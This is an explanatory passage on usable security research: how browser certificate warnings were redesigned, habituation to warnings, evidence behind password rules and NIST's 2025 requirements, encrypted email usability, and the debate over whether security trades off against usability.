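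Technical knowledge did not seem to make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent on Windows. Linux gives no protection against a fake website. Perhaps these users were overconfident or wanted to see what a phishing site looked like.

Laboratory studies had produced much worse results because they tested older warnings, which browsers later improved partly in response to those studies, and because the laboratory itself made people less careful. When another team repeated Sunshine's experiment, 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of a bank login, 53 percent of all participants continued past the warning, but only 36 percent of those who used their own passwords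 did.

### Redesigning the certificate warning

Felt was working at Google by then, and in 2014 she and her colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They wanted users to understand the threat or, failing that, at least to turn back. The old text said that the certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new title read "Your connection is not private", and a short sentence explained that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

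Felt and colleagues tested the wording with 7,537 one-question surveys, which people answered to get past a website's paywall. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which was the correct answer, or put malware on the computer. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7 to 49.2 percent, about what random guessing would produce. When another question asked which data were at risk on a bank's website, most people chose "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer.

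The layout did far more. The researchers made the button for turning back bright blue, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, meaning visual cues that promote the recommended choice even to someone who reads nothing. For a month they showed different versions to randomly chosen users of Chrome's test releases, with more than 4,000 warnings per version. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which the user turned back:

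| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Felt and colleagues credited the layout, because the new text alone made almost no difference. They are probably right, but they did not test the old text in the new layout, so the simpler wording may have helped once the layout had changed. Yellow did worse than grey, although they had expected it to work best as a danger signal.

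When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. The first measurement after the release covered 20.2 million warnings, so users turned back about 5 million more times than they would have at the old rate.

Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms in their data, so it is unclear how many attacks the new warning prevented. If most warnings were false, most of those 5 million decisions kept people away from harmless pages. One can defend this because turning back is usually a minor inconvenience, while an interception can do serious harm. Lost visitors also give website owners a reason to fix their certificates. In terms of the formula from the first section, the redesign led more people to follow the advice, but how much this improved protection depends on how people behave during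 real attacks.

Hiding the option to proceed can also backfire if users think the browser is broken and open another one. Felt and colleagues could not measure how many did so, and relied instead on the absence of complaints in Chrome's help centre. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), on a later redesign of Firefox's warnings, lists keeping such users as a business goal alongside safety. A company that loses users because of its warnings has a reason to make them milder, even if stronger warnings would protect users better.

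### Habituation in the brain

A user who dismisses a warning in two seconds may have decided it is false or may hardly have seen it. Click-through rates don't distinguish between these cases, so in 2014 Anderson, Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University measured attention more directly. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging to track changes in brain activity while people looked repeatedly at security warnings and other software images. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply with repetition for both, but more so for the warnings.

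The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness. The scans are good evidence that people process a familiar image less, even when they have no reason to distrust it. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, because a person can recognise a familiar warning with little effort and still obey it, as most drivers do with stop signs.

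The group also tested a remedy, a "polymorphic" warning that changes its appearance each time it appears. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a dramatic drop in the brain's visual activity after only the second exposure to a warning. Changing warnings held attention better than unchanging ones in two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking mouse movements. Because a single session may not reflect how people respond over time, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) ran the comparison for five days and found that the changing warnings held attention better throughout.

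In the most relevant test, *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people outside the laboratory for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about privacy permissions. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially, while adherence to warnings that changed in appearance fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. Habituation therefore affects what people do, as well as how they respond in a scanner.

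Chrome's redesigned warning, by contrast, lost almost none of its effect over several months, probably because most Chrome users saw a certificate warning once a month at most and had few chances to get used to it. Chrome's figures also average over all users, so they could hide a decline among the few who saw warnings every day.

Changing a warning's appearance can keep people looking at it, but doesn't reduce false alarms. In the base-rate example, a perfectly attentive user still reads 10,000 warnings for every real attack, and now spends longer on each one. If people also learn that the warning is usually wrong, they may read it carefully every time and continue anyway. Changing the appearance makes most sense for a warning that is usually right.

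### Removing the false alarms

Felt's first goal in *Improving SSL warnings*, a set of slides with the same title as the redesign paper, was to show warnings only during an attack. Getting users to understand warnings or follow them came after that. She had imagined that certificate errors came from website owners' mistakes and real attacks. The causes turned out to include wrong clocks on users' computers, antivirus software, school and employer networks, and captive portals, the login pages that appear on Wi-Fi in places such as hotels.

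Most of these problems need fixing, and a warning about attackers does not help anyone fix them. A certificate is valid only between certain dates, so a computer whose clock is a year behind will reject good certificates on many sites. Its owner needs to be told that the clock is wrong. In the earlier example, removing nine out of ten false alarms would cut the time spent reading warnings from about 56 hours to under six for each real threat, which better wording could not do.

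Akhawe and Felt discussed a more ambitious change, in which the browser would compare a site's certificate with the one observers elsewhere on the internet saw, so it would no longer need to trust the issuer. They estimated this would remove 38 to 56 percent of certificate warnings. Warnings about certificates that named the wrong site would remain.

Browsers can also take the decision away from the user. Chrome already did this for some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, by blocking the page after a certificate error and offering no way to continue. These blocks made up 20 percent of all its certificate warnings. They protect people who would have clicked through without looking, but a false alarm locks everyone out until somebody fixes the cause. A company with engineers on call can tolerate this much more easily than a small club whose only volunteer has forgotten to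 renew the certificate.

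## Password rules tested and withdrawn, 2010 to 2025

Researchers can test password rules more directly than warnings, because they can collect the passwords people choose and try to guess them. Interviews and diaries had shown employees changing passwords from name1 to name2, but not how much this helped an attacker. Several teams measured that effect from 2010 onwards.

### Counting guesses

An attacker can guess passwords in two ways. In an online attack, he types them into the login page, where the website can slow him down or lock the account after several wrong attempts. In an offline attack, he has stolen the website's password file and guesses on his own computers, where the website can't limit his attempts. A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, so the attacker hashes each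 guess and looks for a match in the file.

A website's choice of hashing method can matter more than its users' choice of passwords. *Practical Recommendations for Stronger, More Usable Passwords* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) puts an online attacker's limit at about a million guesses and an offline attacker's at about 100 trillion. At an assumed 10 billion guesses a second, the offline attack would take less than three hours. If the website used a hashing method slow enough to limit the attacker to 10,000 guesses a second, the same attack would take more than 300 years.

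A password's guess number is how many guesses an attacker would need to find it, starting with the most likely passwords. Researchers usually run several cracking programs and take the lowest guess number, to allow for an expert attacker. Because guess numbers depend on the passwords people choose, they can differ enormously from older estimates that counted possible combinations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the best-known guidance on passwords, gives an example. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, a user who would have picked "password" is relatively likely to pick "Password1!" if the rules demand a capital, a number and a symbol. Counting combinations makes this look like a huge improvement:

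eight lower-case letters: 26^8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11

ten characters of any type: 95^10 ≈ 6.0 × 10^19

The second number is about 290 million times the first. But attackers know how people respond to such rules. An attacker might take each common word, capitalise the first letter, and add a digit and one of ten popular symbols. That gives 10 × 10 = 100 versions of each word to try, so the rule multiplies the attacker's work by only 100. If "Password1!" has already appeared in a leak, the attacker may try it almost immediately.

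### Forced expiry

Many employers make staff change their passwords every few months. When such rules first appeared, cracking a password could take months, so a regular change might come before the attacker succeeded. Faster computers weakened that argument, but not the argument that changing a password locks out someone who has already stolen it.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this second argument at the University of North Carolina, where everyone had to choose a new password every three months. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and could not repeat one from the past year. The university gave the researchers 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the account names. They cracked 31,075 of these, which left them with 7,752 accounts for which they knew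 an old password and could look for a later one.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows one old password. Their program made small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "$steve27" into "27$steve". They used four fifths of the accounts to determine which changes worked most often, and the program tried them in that order on the rest. It found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each one it found. For online attacks, where guesses are limited, a shorter list of changes worked within five guesses for 13 percent of accounts and within ten for 18 percent.

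The sample is biased towards weak passwords, because the researchers included an account only if they had cracked one of its passwords by other means or from a related password. But even if none of the 2,622 excluded accounts had been predictable, the share of predictable accounts would be about 31 percent.

In 59 percent of these accounts, changing the password shut out a thief using this program. That helps only if he has not already taken what he wanted, and a thief who gets in at a random point in a three-month cycle has an average of about six weeks before the password changes. Expiry therefore gives partial protection against an intruder who wants to stay for a long time, but it requires every user to choose a new password four times a year.

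A stronger password did not reliably lead to a less predictable replacement. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength. Their program broke 54 percent of the accounts in the weakest fifth, 22 percent in the next, and 40 to 44 percent in each of the three strongest. They suggested that people who had worked hard on one good password were unwilling to do so again three months later. This explanation would fit the compliance budget model, though they thought it needed more testing.

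Expiry has even less to offer against an attacker who starts without an old password. Suppose passwords are random and he can try every possible one in exactly a year. Without expiry he is certain to succeed. If the user changes the password every quarter, he has a 25 percent chance before each change, and his chance over the year is:

1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68

Changing the password every day would only lower the attacker's chance of guessing it within the year to 63 percent. Expiry would reduce the chance by less for an attacker who is faster or slower than the one in this example. Adding one more random character, chosen from 95, would cut the chance in this example to about 1 percent without regular password changes.

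The rule requiring frequent password changes lasted for years out of habit. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* reports that Lorrie Cranor, a password researcher, went to work for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and asked its social media staff about the advice. They replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days. When she raised the matter with the agency's information chiefs, they asked for research, and the North Carolina study was the most relevant she could offer.

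### Comparing rules

Cranor also worked on a long series of experiments at Carnegie Mellon University. These usually examined a traditional rule that required eight characters, all four character types (capitals, lower-case letters, digits and symbols) and no dictionary words. Shay, Komanduri and colleagues, in *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?*, examined evidence that longer passwords with fewer other requirements could be easier to use and sometimes stronger. Habib, Colnago and colleagues (2017), in *Password Creation in the Presence of Blacklists*, studied whether people whose first choice is on a list of forbidden passwords (now usually called a blocklist) go on to choose something much stronger or only slightly different.

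Tan and colleagues then compared these ideas in two experiments in 2019. They asked paid online workers to imagine that their email provider had suffered a breach and that they needed a new password. In all, 8,322 people created a password under a randomly assigned set of rules. Two days later the researchers invited them back to see whether they remembered it.

Besides length and character types, the experiments covered two kinds of blocklist. One held 555 million leaked passwords and rejected only exact matches. The other rejected passwords containing a five-character fragment of any of 96,480 common ones. The researchers also tested a minimum-strength rule, in which a program trained on leaked passwords estimates how many guesses an attacker would need to find the user's password and rejects the password if that number is too low. The table gives the share of passwords guessed within a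 million attempts (online) and 10^14 attempts (offline), and the share of people who found creating a password difficult or annoying.

| Experiment | Rule | Guessed online | Guessed offline | Difficult | Annoying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 characters | 6.3% | 48.2% | 25% | 28% |
| 1 | 8 characters, four types | 5.4% | 48.4% | 31% | 35% |
| 1 | 8 characters, large blocklist | 0% | 41.9% | 24% | 28% |
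| 1 | 8 characters, fragment blocklist | 0% | 24.4% | 49% | 47% |
| 1 | 8 characters, strength 10^6 | 1.0% | 48.3% | 22% | 33% |
| 1 | 16 characters, strength 10^6 | 0.4% | 15.2% | 37% | 45% |
| 2 | 8 characters, large blocklist | 0.7% | 43.0% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 characters, four types, large blocklist | 3.1% | 50.6% | 29% | 33% |
| 2 | 12 characters, strength 10^10 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 28% | 38% |

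Tan and colleagues found that requiring four character types made almost no difference to how many passwords they could guess, although earlier experiments had found that it helped. They attribute the change partly to users, who now tend to include more types than required, and partly to cracking programs, which have improved most on passwords with three or four types.

The results of replacing the four-type rule with the large blocklist support claim B from the first section, that an easier safeguard can protect better than one that is stronger in theory. With the blocklist, the share of passwords guessed online fell from 5.4 percent to zero, even though it permits all-lower-case passwords and so looks weaker if one counts combinations. The share of people who had difficulty fell from 31 to 24 percent. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the blocklist was at least no harder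 to satisfy.

In the second experiment, requiring all four character types in addition to the large blocklist made passwords weaker against both online and offline guessing. Tan and colleagues suspect that weak passwords with all four types are rarer in leaks, so the blocklist misses more of them, but they want further research to confirm the effect. Participants did not find the policy significantly easier without the character-type requirement.

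Other results show a conflict between security and usability. With the same strength threshold, raising the minimum length from 8 to 16 characters cut the share of passwords guessed offline from 48 to 15 percent, but raised the share of people who found it difficult to create one from 22 to 37 percent. The longer minimum did not make passwords harder to remember. Among people who said they typed theirs from memory two days later, 82 percent succeeded with the longer minimum and 79 percent with the shorter one. The fragment blocklist caused even more difficulty. A quarter of the people assigned to it gave up before finishing the first session, and 65 percent of those who stayed wrote their password down or stored it.

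With the strength threshold fixed at 10^10, raising the minimum length from 8 to 12 characters cut the share of passwords guessed offline from 32 to 20 percent, and people did not report significantly more difficulty or annoyance. Tan and colleagues recommend a 12-character minimum with this threshold for accounts that need protection against offline attacks. A designer can therefore improve security without measurably reducing usability until the rules are fairly good, after which more security means less usability.

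The extra strength may not be worth having. Tan and colleagues cite an argument by Dinei Florêncio and others that effort spent on resisting more than a million guesses is usually wasted unless the password can survive 10^14. A password that survives 10 billion guesses is safe online, but the fast offline attacker described earlier would crack it in one second. Tan and colleagues answer that people reuse passwords on badly protected websites, and that slow hashing can make strength between a million and 10^14 guesses useful again. They also found that a higher threshold led more people to choose passwords that survived all 10^14 guesses. These are good replies for an email or bank account, but less so for an account that holds nothing of value and has a unique password.

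Participants in these experiments created passwords for imaginary accounts, though Tan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people in such studies choose passwords much as they do for accounts they care about. All participants also had a meter that gave immediate advice. The same rules may lead to weaker passwords and more annoyance on a website that only displays an error message after the user presses a button.

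### NIST changes its advice

NIST's early guidance measured password strength in bits, as Saltzer had in 1974, and added bits for passwords that met certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues used this method to sort the accounts in their study, adding six bits to any password that passed a dictionary test. The guidance also gave credit for rules that required capitals and symbols, so "Password1!" could score well. Tan and colleagues say early password advice rested mostly on common sense and expert opinion.

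In June 2017 NIST reversed its position and advised against routine password expiry and composition rules, which demand particular character types (NIST, 2017). *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that resisting offline attacks would take much longer passwords, and that even then users might choose predictable ones. NIST therefore shifted as much of the burden as possible from the person who has to remember the password to the organisation that checks it.

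The next full revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It came out in July 2025 and turned the advice of 2017 into requirements, by replacing "SHOULD NOT" with "SHALL NOT". The current text is in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, where a verifier is the system that checks a password and a CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that manages the account. The main rules are:

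- Length: a password used alone must have "a minimum of 15 characters in length". One used only together with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, may be shorter but needs at least eight.
- Character types: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT impose other composition rules".
- Expiry: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.
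- Blocklist: verifiers "SHALL compare the prospective secret against a blocklist" of common, expected or compromised passwords, and the user must hear why a password was rejected.
- Password managers: verifiers "SHALL allow the use of password managers and autofill functionality".

Verifiers must also limit the number of failed attempts, and store passwords as hashes that are expensive to compute.

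NIST relaxed some password rules but tightened the one on length. Security Boulevard's *NIST Recommends Some Common Sense Password Rules* (2024) quotes a late draft that required eight characters and recommended 15. The final version requires 15 for passwords used alone, close to the length at which Tan and colleagues measured a clear rise in difficulty for users. Their results suggest that the longer minimum gives real protection against offline attacks, although it would still allow "passwordpassword", which has 16 characters, unless a blocklist or strength check rejected it. An organisation can let its users have shorter passwords by adding a second factor, but using that takes effort too.

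NIST and the Carnegie Mellon researchers disagree about very large blocklists. NIST says they add little security and frustrate users. Tan and colleagues found that an exact-match list of about 96,000 passwords hardly helped, while the list of 555 million did, without making passwords noticeably harder to create. The disagreement is about how many guesses an attacker gets. If a website locks an account after 100 wrong guesses, a short list of the most popular passwords is enough. Tan and colleagues allowed for a million guesses, which lets an attacker try many passwords that aren't on a short list.

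They also tested the smaller list with software that ignored digits and symbols before looking for a match, so that "password" on the list also ruled out "password1!". This cut the share of passwords guessed online from about 5 percent to 1 percent. NIST tells verifiers to compare the entire password and not the words inside it. That rule spares users the frustration of the fragment blocklist but, read literally, also forbids this milder and more useful check.

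### Which websites set strict rules

In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010), Florêncio and Herley compared 75 websites to find out why some accepted simple six-character passwords while others imposed elaborate rules. They found that sites that were larger, protected more valuable things, or were attacked more often did not tend to have stricter rules. Some of the largest and most attacked sites allowed fairly weak passwords. Strict rules were more typical of universities and government agencies, while websites that carried advertising or had to compete for users had looser ones.

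Florêncio and Herley concluded that the strict sites were less likely to lose users by annoying them, rather than that they faced greater dangers. A student has to use her own university's login page, while a shopper can easily buy somewhere else. This is plausible, though a large company can also accept weaker passwords because it has staff and software to spot suspicious logins. A comparison of websites cannot fully separate the two explanations.

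Competition for users has not produced good rules either. Princeton University's *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022) summarises a study that tried 40 of the most common passwords on 120 top websites. Of these sites, 71 accepted all 40 passwords, including "12345678" and "rockyou", and another 19 blocked fewer than half. The study predates NIST's 2025 requirements, which private companies do not have to follow. Fear of annoying customers does not explain these weak rules well, because in Tan's first experiment only 23 percent of the people who faced the large blocklist noticed it rejecting a password they wanted.

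## The dispute over whether the trade-off is real, 1999 to 2017

Tan's password experiments gave some support to both sides of the argument over whether security reduces usability. The same question had come up with encrypted email twenty years earlier. The best-known encryption program was PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). Its maker had given version 5.0 a new graphical interface and advertised it as suitable for novices. Whitten and Tygar tested that claim in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999).

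### Twelve people and 90 minutes

The 12 participants were experienced email users who had been to college, but none could explain the difference between a public and a private key. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to email the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues, encrypted and signed. In PGP this meant:

1. creating a pair of keys, one public and one private;
2. giving the colleagues the public key;
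3. fetching the colleagues' public keys, usually from a server;
4. encrypting the message with the colleagues' public keys and signing it with one's own private key.

Four of the 12 succeeded within 90 minutes. Three emailed the secret without encrypting it, and one of them believed the software had encrypted it for him.

The participants' main difficulty was understanding that a sender needs the recipient's key, not finding the right button. Eleven people eventually got PGP to encrypt something, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the result. Only two of the seven corrected the mistake in time. Another participant created a new key pair for each colleague and encrypted the message with those.

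Twelve is a small sample, and by a standard statistical calculation, four successes in 12 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 61 percent. But even at the top of that range, about two in five people would fail. The test was also easier than real use in one way, because the experimenter posed as a colleague and told participants when a message had arrived unencrypted or unreadable. Outside the laboratory, someone who exposes a secret may never find out. On the other hand, participants had only 90 minutes with unfamiliar software, so the test is weak evidence of how people would manage after a month.

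Whitten and Tygar concluded that ordinary good interface design is not enough for security, and named five properties that make it harder:

- Unmotivated users: people want to send email, not manage security, so they put off learning about it or assume it is working.
- Abstraction: security depends on abstract rules about who may do what. Programmers write such rules all the time, but many other people find them alien.
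- Lack of feedback: a security setup is hard to summarise on a screen, and only the user knows what it is supposed to achieve.
- The barn door: once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not read it.
- The weakest link: a single mistake can undo everything else, so users can't safely learn by trying things out, as they would with a word processor.

The last two properties fit the test results well. All three people who exposed the secret did so while exploring the program.

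This implies that the interface of secure software has to do more, not that the software has to be hard to use. Whitten and Tygar called security software usable only if people know which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. By that definition, a pleasant program that leads people to leak secrets is not usable, so the definition itself removes part of the supposed conflict.

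One of Whitten and Tygar's recommendations did give up some security for usability. PGP rated each public key by how sure the user could be that it belonged to the named person. Whitten and Tygar wanted to hide these ratings from beginners, who mostly needed protection from eavesdroppers rather than from someone planting a false key. They expected some security experts to find this alarming.

### Encryption by default

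Seven years later, Sheng, Hyland and Koranda ran a pilot study with PGP 9, in which participants had to create, exchange, check and back up keys, and encrypt and sign email. Participants still struggled to manage keys. Automation had also worsened the lack of feedback, the third of the five properties, because PGP 9 encrypted and decrypted so unobtrusively that participants were unsure whether it had encrypted a message at all.

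That problem can be avoided. Researchers compared two versions of an encrypted webmail tool that differed only in whether encryption was manual or automatic. People found both versions equally usable, understood them equally well and were equally good at avoiding mistakes. Both also scored higher on a standard usability questionnaire than any earlier secure email tool.

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp took automation further. The app creates the keys, uploads the public one to the company's server, fetches the recipient's key and encrypts every message. WhatsApp finished turning this on for all its users in 2016. Users of such an app can't make most of the errors seen in the PGP test, such as forgetting to encrypt, using their own key instead of the recipient's, or creating keys for their colleagues.

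But the user now depends on the company's server to supply the right key. Suppose Amira writes to Ben for the first time, and someone has taken control of the server. The attacker sends Amira's app a false key, reads her message, encrypts it again with Ben's real key and passes it on. Both apps appear to work normally. To detect this, Amira and Ben have to compare a code that their apps calculate from the keys, in person or over a channel that the attacker doesn't control.

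The PGP test gives some idea of how people handle such checks. Of the eight participants who obtained their colleagues' keys, only three wondered aloud whether to trust the keys. One noticed that the campaign manager had signed them all and reasonably took this as evidence that they were genuine. Another raised the question in the last five minutes and got no further. The third was so worried that she made no progress in her remaining ten minutes. None of the three used PGP's ratings. Comparing two codes is simpler than judging signatures, so people may do better in a messaging app. But unlike most people sending a message, these participants had a secret to protect and a task that was about security.

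A few careful users can partly protect everyone else. Suppose 1 percent of pairs compare their codes. An attacker who plants false keys for 500 pairs then has less than a 1 percent chance that none of them checks:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

An attacker who targets a single pair has a 99 percent chance of escaping notice. Default encryption therefore protects much better against mass surveillance than against an attack on one chosen person. Even the first figure assumes that people who find a mismatch take it seriously. Codes also change when someone gets a new phone, so a mismatch can be a false alarm, like most certificate warnings.

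Some encrypted email systems went further and let a third party hold users' private keys. This spares users the hardest parts of managing keys but makes their email less secure, because the third party, or anyone who breaks into its computers, can read it.

### The case against the trade-off

Security and usability conflict because software has incomplete information about what the user wants. The two goals seem opposed because security makes actions harder and usability makes them easier, but security is only meant to stop actions the user does not want. If software could identify exactly which actions the user wanted, it could allow those and block everything else, and the goals would not conflict.

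People often supply that information as they work. Desktop computers traditionally let every program open any of the user's files, so a malicious program could read them all. One remedy is to ask the user for permission each time a program wants to open a file. A better one is to give the program access to a file only when the user picks it in the ordinary "Open" window. This makes the user much safer without adding any clicks or prompts.

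This method has limits. A program that searches the whole disk needs access to more than one file at a time. When someone clicks a link in an email that leads to a fake bank, the click does not show whether they wanted that site or the real bank. In such cases a designer may have to rely on a warning, which has the problems found in studies of browser warnings.

*In Search of Usable Security* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2004) describes a practical example from the Palo Alto Research Center, where administrators wanted a secure wireless network that used certificates to identify its users. The researchers had long experience of certificates and thought they could help staff avoid the usual difficulties, but they could not. They then built a system that cut the time needed to join the network by a factor of about 100, and users liked it. The original difficulty had come from a bad enrolment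 procedure, not from any need for security to be slow.

By 2016 some researchers were calling the trade-off a myth. *The security-usability tradeoff myth* (Sasse and Smith, 2016) introduced a security magazine's special issue on the subject. In a roundtable for the issue, *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths* (2016), Sasse and Smith discussed the myth's origins with Herley and the academics Heather Lipford and Kami Vaniea. In his column for the same issue, *Security Design*, the security writer Schneier (2016) argued that designers should stop trying to fix the user. He wrote that people cannot learn to avoid links after the industry spent two decades teaching them to click on them. He wanted security that works given what people actually do, and quoted Kerckhoffs's sixth requirement in support.

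Herley's own position was less sweeping than the roundtable's title. In *More is Not the Answer* (2014), he objected to security experts' habit of asking users for more: stronger passwords, more attention to warnings, more thought before each click. He pointed out that even a small demand is expensive when it falls on everyone. If two billion people each spend five seconds a day typing passwords, the total is:

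2,000,000,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 2.8 million hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 1,389 years of full-time work every day.

He also compared two ways to protect passwords from an attacker who steals a website's password file. One is to ask every user for a much stronger password, which takes a total effort proportional to the number of users. The other is for the website's engineers to protect the file so well that stealing it gives the attacker no advantage. Herley suggested that the engineers' work grows, at worst, with the logarithm of the number of users. By his estimate, the number of people online rose from about two million in 1990 to two billion in 2013. That multiplies the users' total effort by 1,000 but the engineers' by only about 1.5.

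Herley wanted security advice to be "effort-neutral", so that anyone who asked users to do something new would also name something they could stop doing. Sasse (2017) cited his essay in her slides for a rule that designers should not waste people's effort or interrupt what they are doing. But Herley also granted that more user effort can reduce harm in many ways, and thought the hope that security "should just work" was probably too optimistic. If more effort can improve security, there is a trade-off, even if most of the advice people received was not worth the effort.

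Smith's later work supports the same reading. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023) offered eight principles for developers "who must weigh usability and security tradeoffs". If the myth is the opposite of claim C, it is the belief that every gain in usability must reduce security. Someone can consistently use the quoted phrase and still object to that belief, because it can be false even if some trade-offs exist.

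### Thirty-five alternatives to passwords

Herley also helped produce the best evidence that some trade-offs are real. In *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2012) rated passwords and 35 other ways to log in to a website on 25 possible benefits. Eight concerned usability, 11 security and privacy, and six deployability, meaning how cheaply and easily websites and users could adopt a scheme. For each benefit, a scheme could score yes, almost or no.

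The following selection includes OpenID, which lets people use one account to log in to many websites, and a password manager built into the Firefox browser. SecurID is a small device that displays a new six-digit code every minute, which the user types along with a PIN.

| Benefit | Password | Firefox manager | OpenID | SecurID | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to remember | No | Almost | Almost | No | Yes |
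| Nothing to carry | Yes | Almost | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quick to use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost | Almost |
| Easy recovery after loss | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Negligible cost per user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works with existing websites | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resists offline guessing | No | No | Almost | Yes | No |
| Resists phishing | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No third party to trust | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

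Every alternative was worse than passwords on at least one of the 25 benefits, and no scheme offered all eight usability benefits. SecurID beat passwords on most of the security measures, but users had to carry a device for each website and wait for a new one if they lost it. People using fingerprints had nothing to remember, but they could not replace their fingerprints if an attacker copied the data.

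This doesn't mean that passwords were the best choice for every purpose. Bonneau and colleagues gave a formula for readers who wanted an overall ranking:

score = sum of (weight of each benefit × the scheme's rating for it)

They declined to choose the weights, because these depend on what the account protects. A bank, for example, might give resistance to phishing a weight of 5 and easy recovery a weight of 1. If each yes in the table counts as 1 and each no as 0, SecurID scores 5 on these two benefits and a password scores 1. A hobby forum with the opposite weights would get the opposite result and choose passwords, even though it agreed with the bank about how each scheme performs.

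Passwords owed some of their advantage to how the benefits were defined. Bonneau and colleagues acknowledged that they had defined four of the six deployability benefits by what passwords already did. A rival scheme could therefore match passwords on these benefits but not beat them, and it lost a mark if it needed changes to a website's login system. Such losses reflect the difficulty of changing the web more than a conflict between security and usability.

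The conflict is smaller when deployability is set aside, but it remains. OpenID then does worse than passwords on only one measure of usability, ease of learning, because having a web address as their identity confused people. It also does worse on privacy and trust, since the company that runs the account could misuse it or track which websites the person visits. The Firefox password manager still does worse on recovery, because a user who forgets the master password loses access to all the others. Its users also need to carry one of their own devices when they travel.

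The ratings were expert judgments, not results from user tests. One of the four authors rated each scheme, and the others reviewed the ratings and compared them across schemes. The authors had helped to design four of the schemes, and invited readers to check that they had rated these fairly. One card reader for online banking got full marks for security, although other researchers had found major flaws in it. SecurID got its mark for resisting phishing because a stolen code expires after a minute, but the definition of resistance left out attackers who immediately pass a code on to the real website. Attackers had also stolen the database behind SecurID's codes in March 2011, leaving only a PIN to protect each account until the user received a new device.

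### The Pareto frontier

Bonneau and colleagues described the situation as a "Pareto equilibrium", in which replacing passwords means exchanging one set of compromises for another. The idea comes from economics. A design is on the Pareto frontier if every available alternative that is better on one measure is worse on another. A design that is not on the frontier can be replaced by one that is better on some measure and no worse on any other.

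Here are five ways to send an encrypted message, with invented numbers. The second column measures usability as the share of messages that people protect correctly. The third is the share of attacks that the encryption stops when a message is protected correctly. The last is the product of the two, as in the formula from the first section.

| Design | Protected correctly | Attacks stopped | Product |
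|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, confusing screens | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Manual, clear screens | 70% | 95% | 67% |
| Manual, compulsory key check | 60% | 99% | 59% |
| Automatic, server supplies keys | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Automatic, provider holds private keys | 99% | 60% | 59% |

Going by the second and third columns, only the design with confusing screens is not on the frontier. The manual design with clear screens is just as strong and much easier to use, so it is a myth that making the confusing program more usable would weaken its security. The trade-off is real among the other four designs, which are all on the frontier, because moving from any of them to another means giving something up.

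The two sides also mean different things by "security". Saltzer's 1974 password calculation started with strength on paper, which the third column measures. Sasse and Schneier care about the protection people get in practice, which is closer to the last column. If we use the last column as the measure of security, the automatic design with keys from a server beats all three manual designs on both security and usability. Only the two automatic designs remain on the frontier. The design in which the provider holds the private keys is still slightly easier to use, so only a small part of the conflict remains. This result illustrates claim B, because the designs that looked strongest protected fewer people.

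The last column is an average, though. A journalist hiding a source from her government may be willing to do every step correctly each time. For her the second column is 100 percent for every design, so the compulsory key check stops 99 percent of attacks and the automatic design stops only 85 percent. She is right to prefer the compulsory check, even though most people would find it unbearable. Herley similarly noted that the same browser has to protect both casual surfing and major financial transactions.

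A messaging app can partly serve both groups by encrypting automatically and leaving the key check optional. Suppose people use this app properly as often as the automatic design in the table, and one user in ten checks keys, which raises the share of attacks stopped for that user from 85 to 99 percent. The rate of proper use multiplied by the average share of attacks stopped then rises from about 83 to 85 percent, and nobody else has to do anything extra. The journalist still has to know the option exists and persuade her source to use it.

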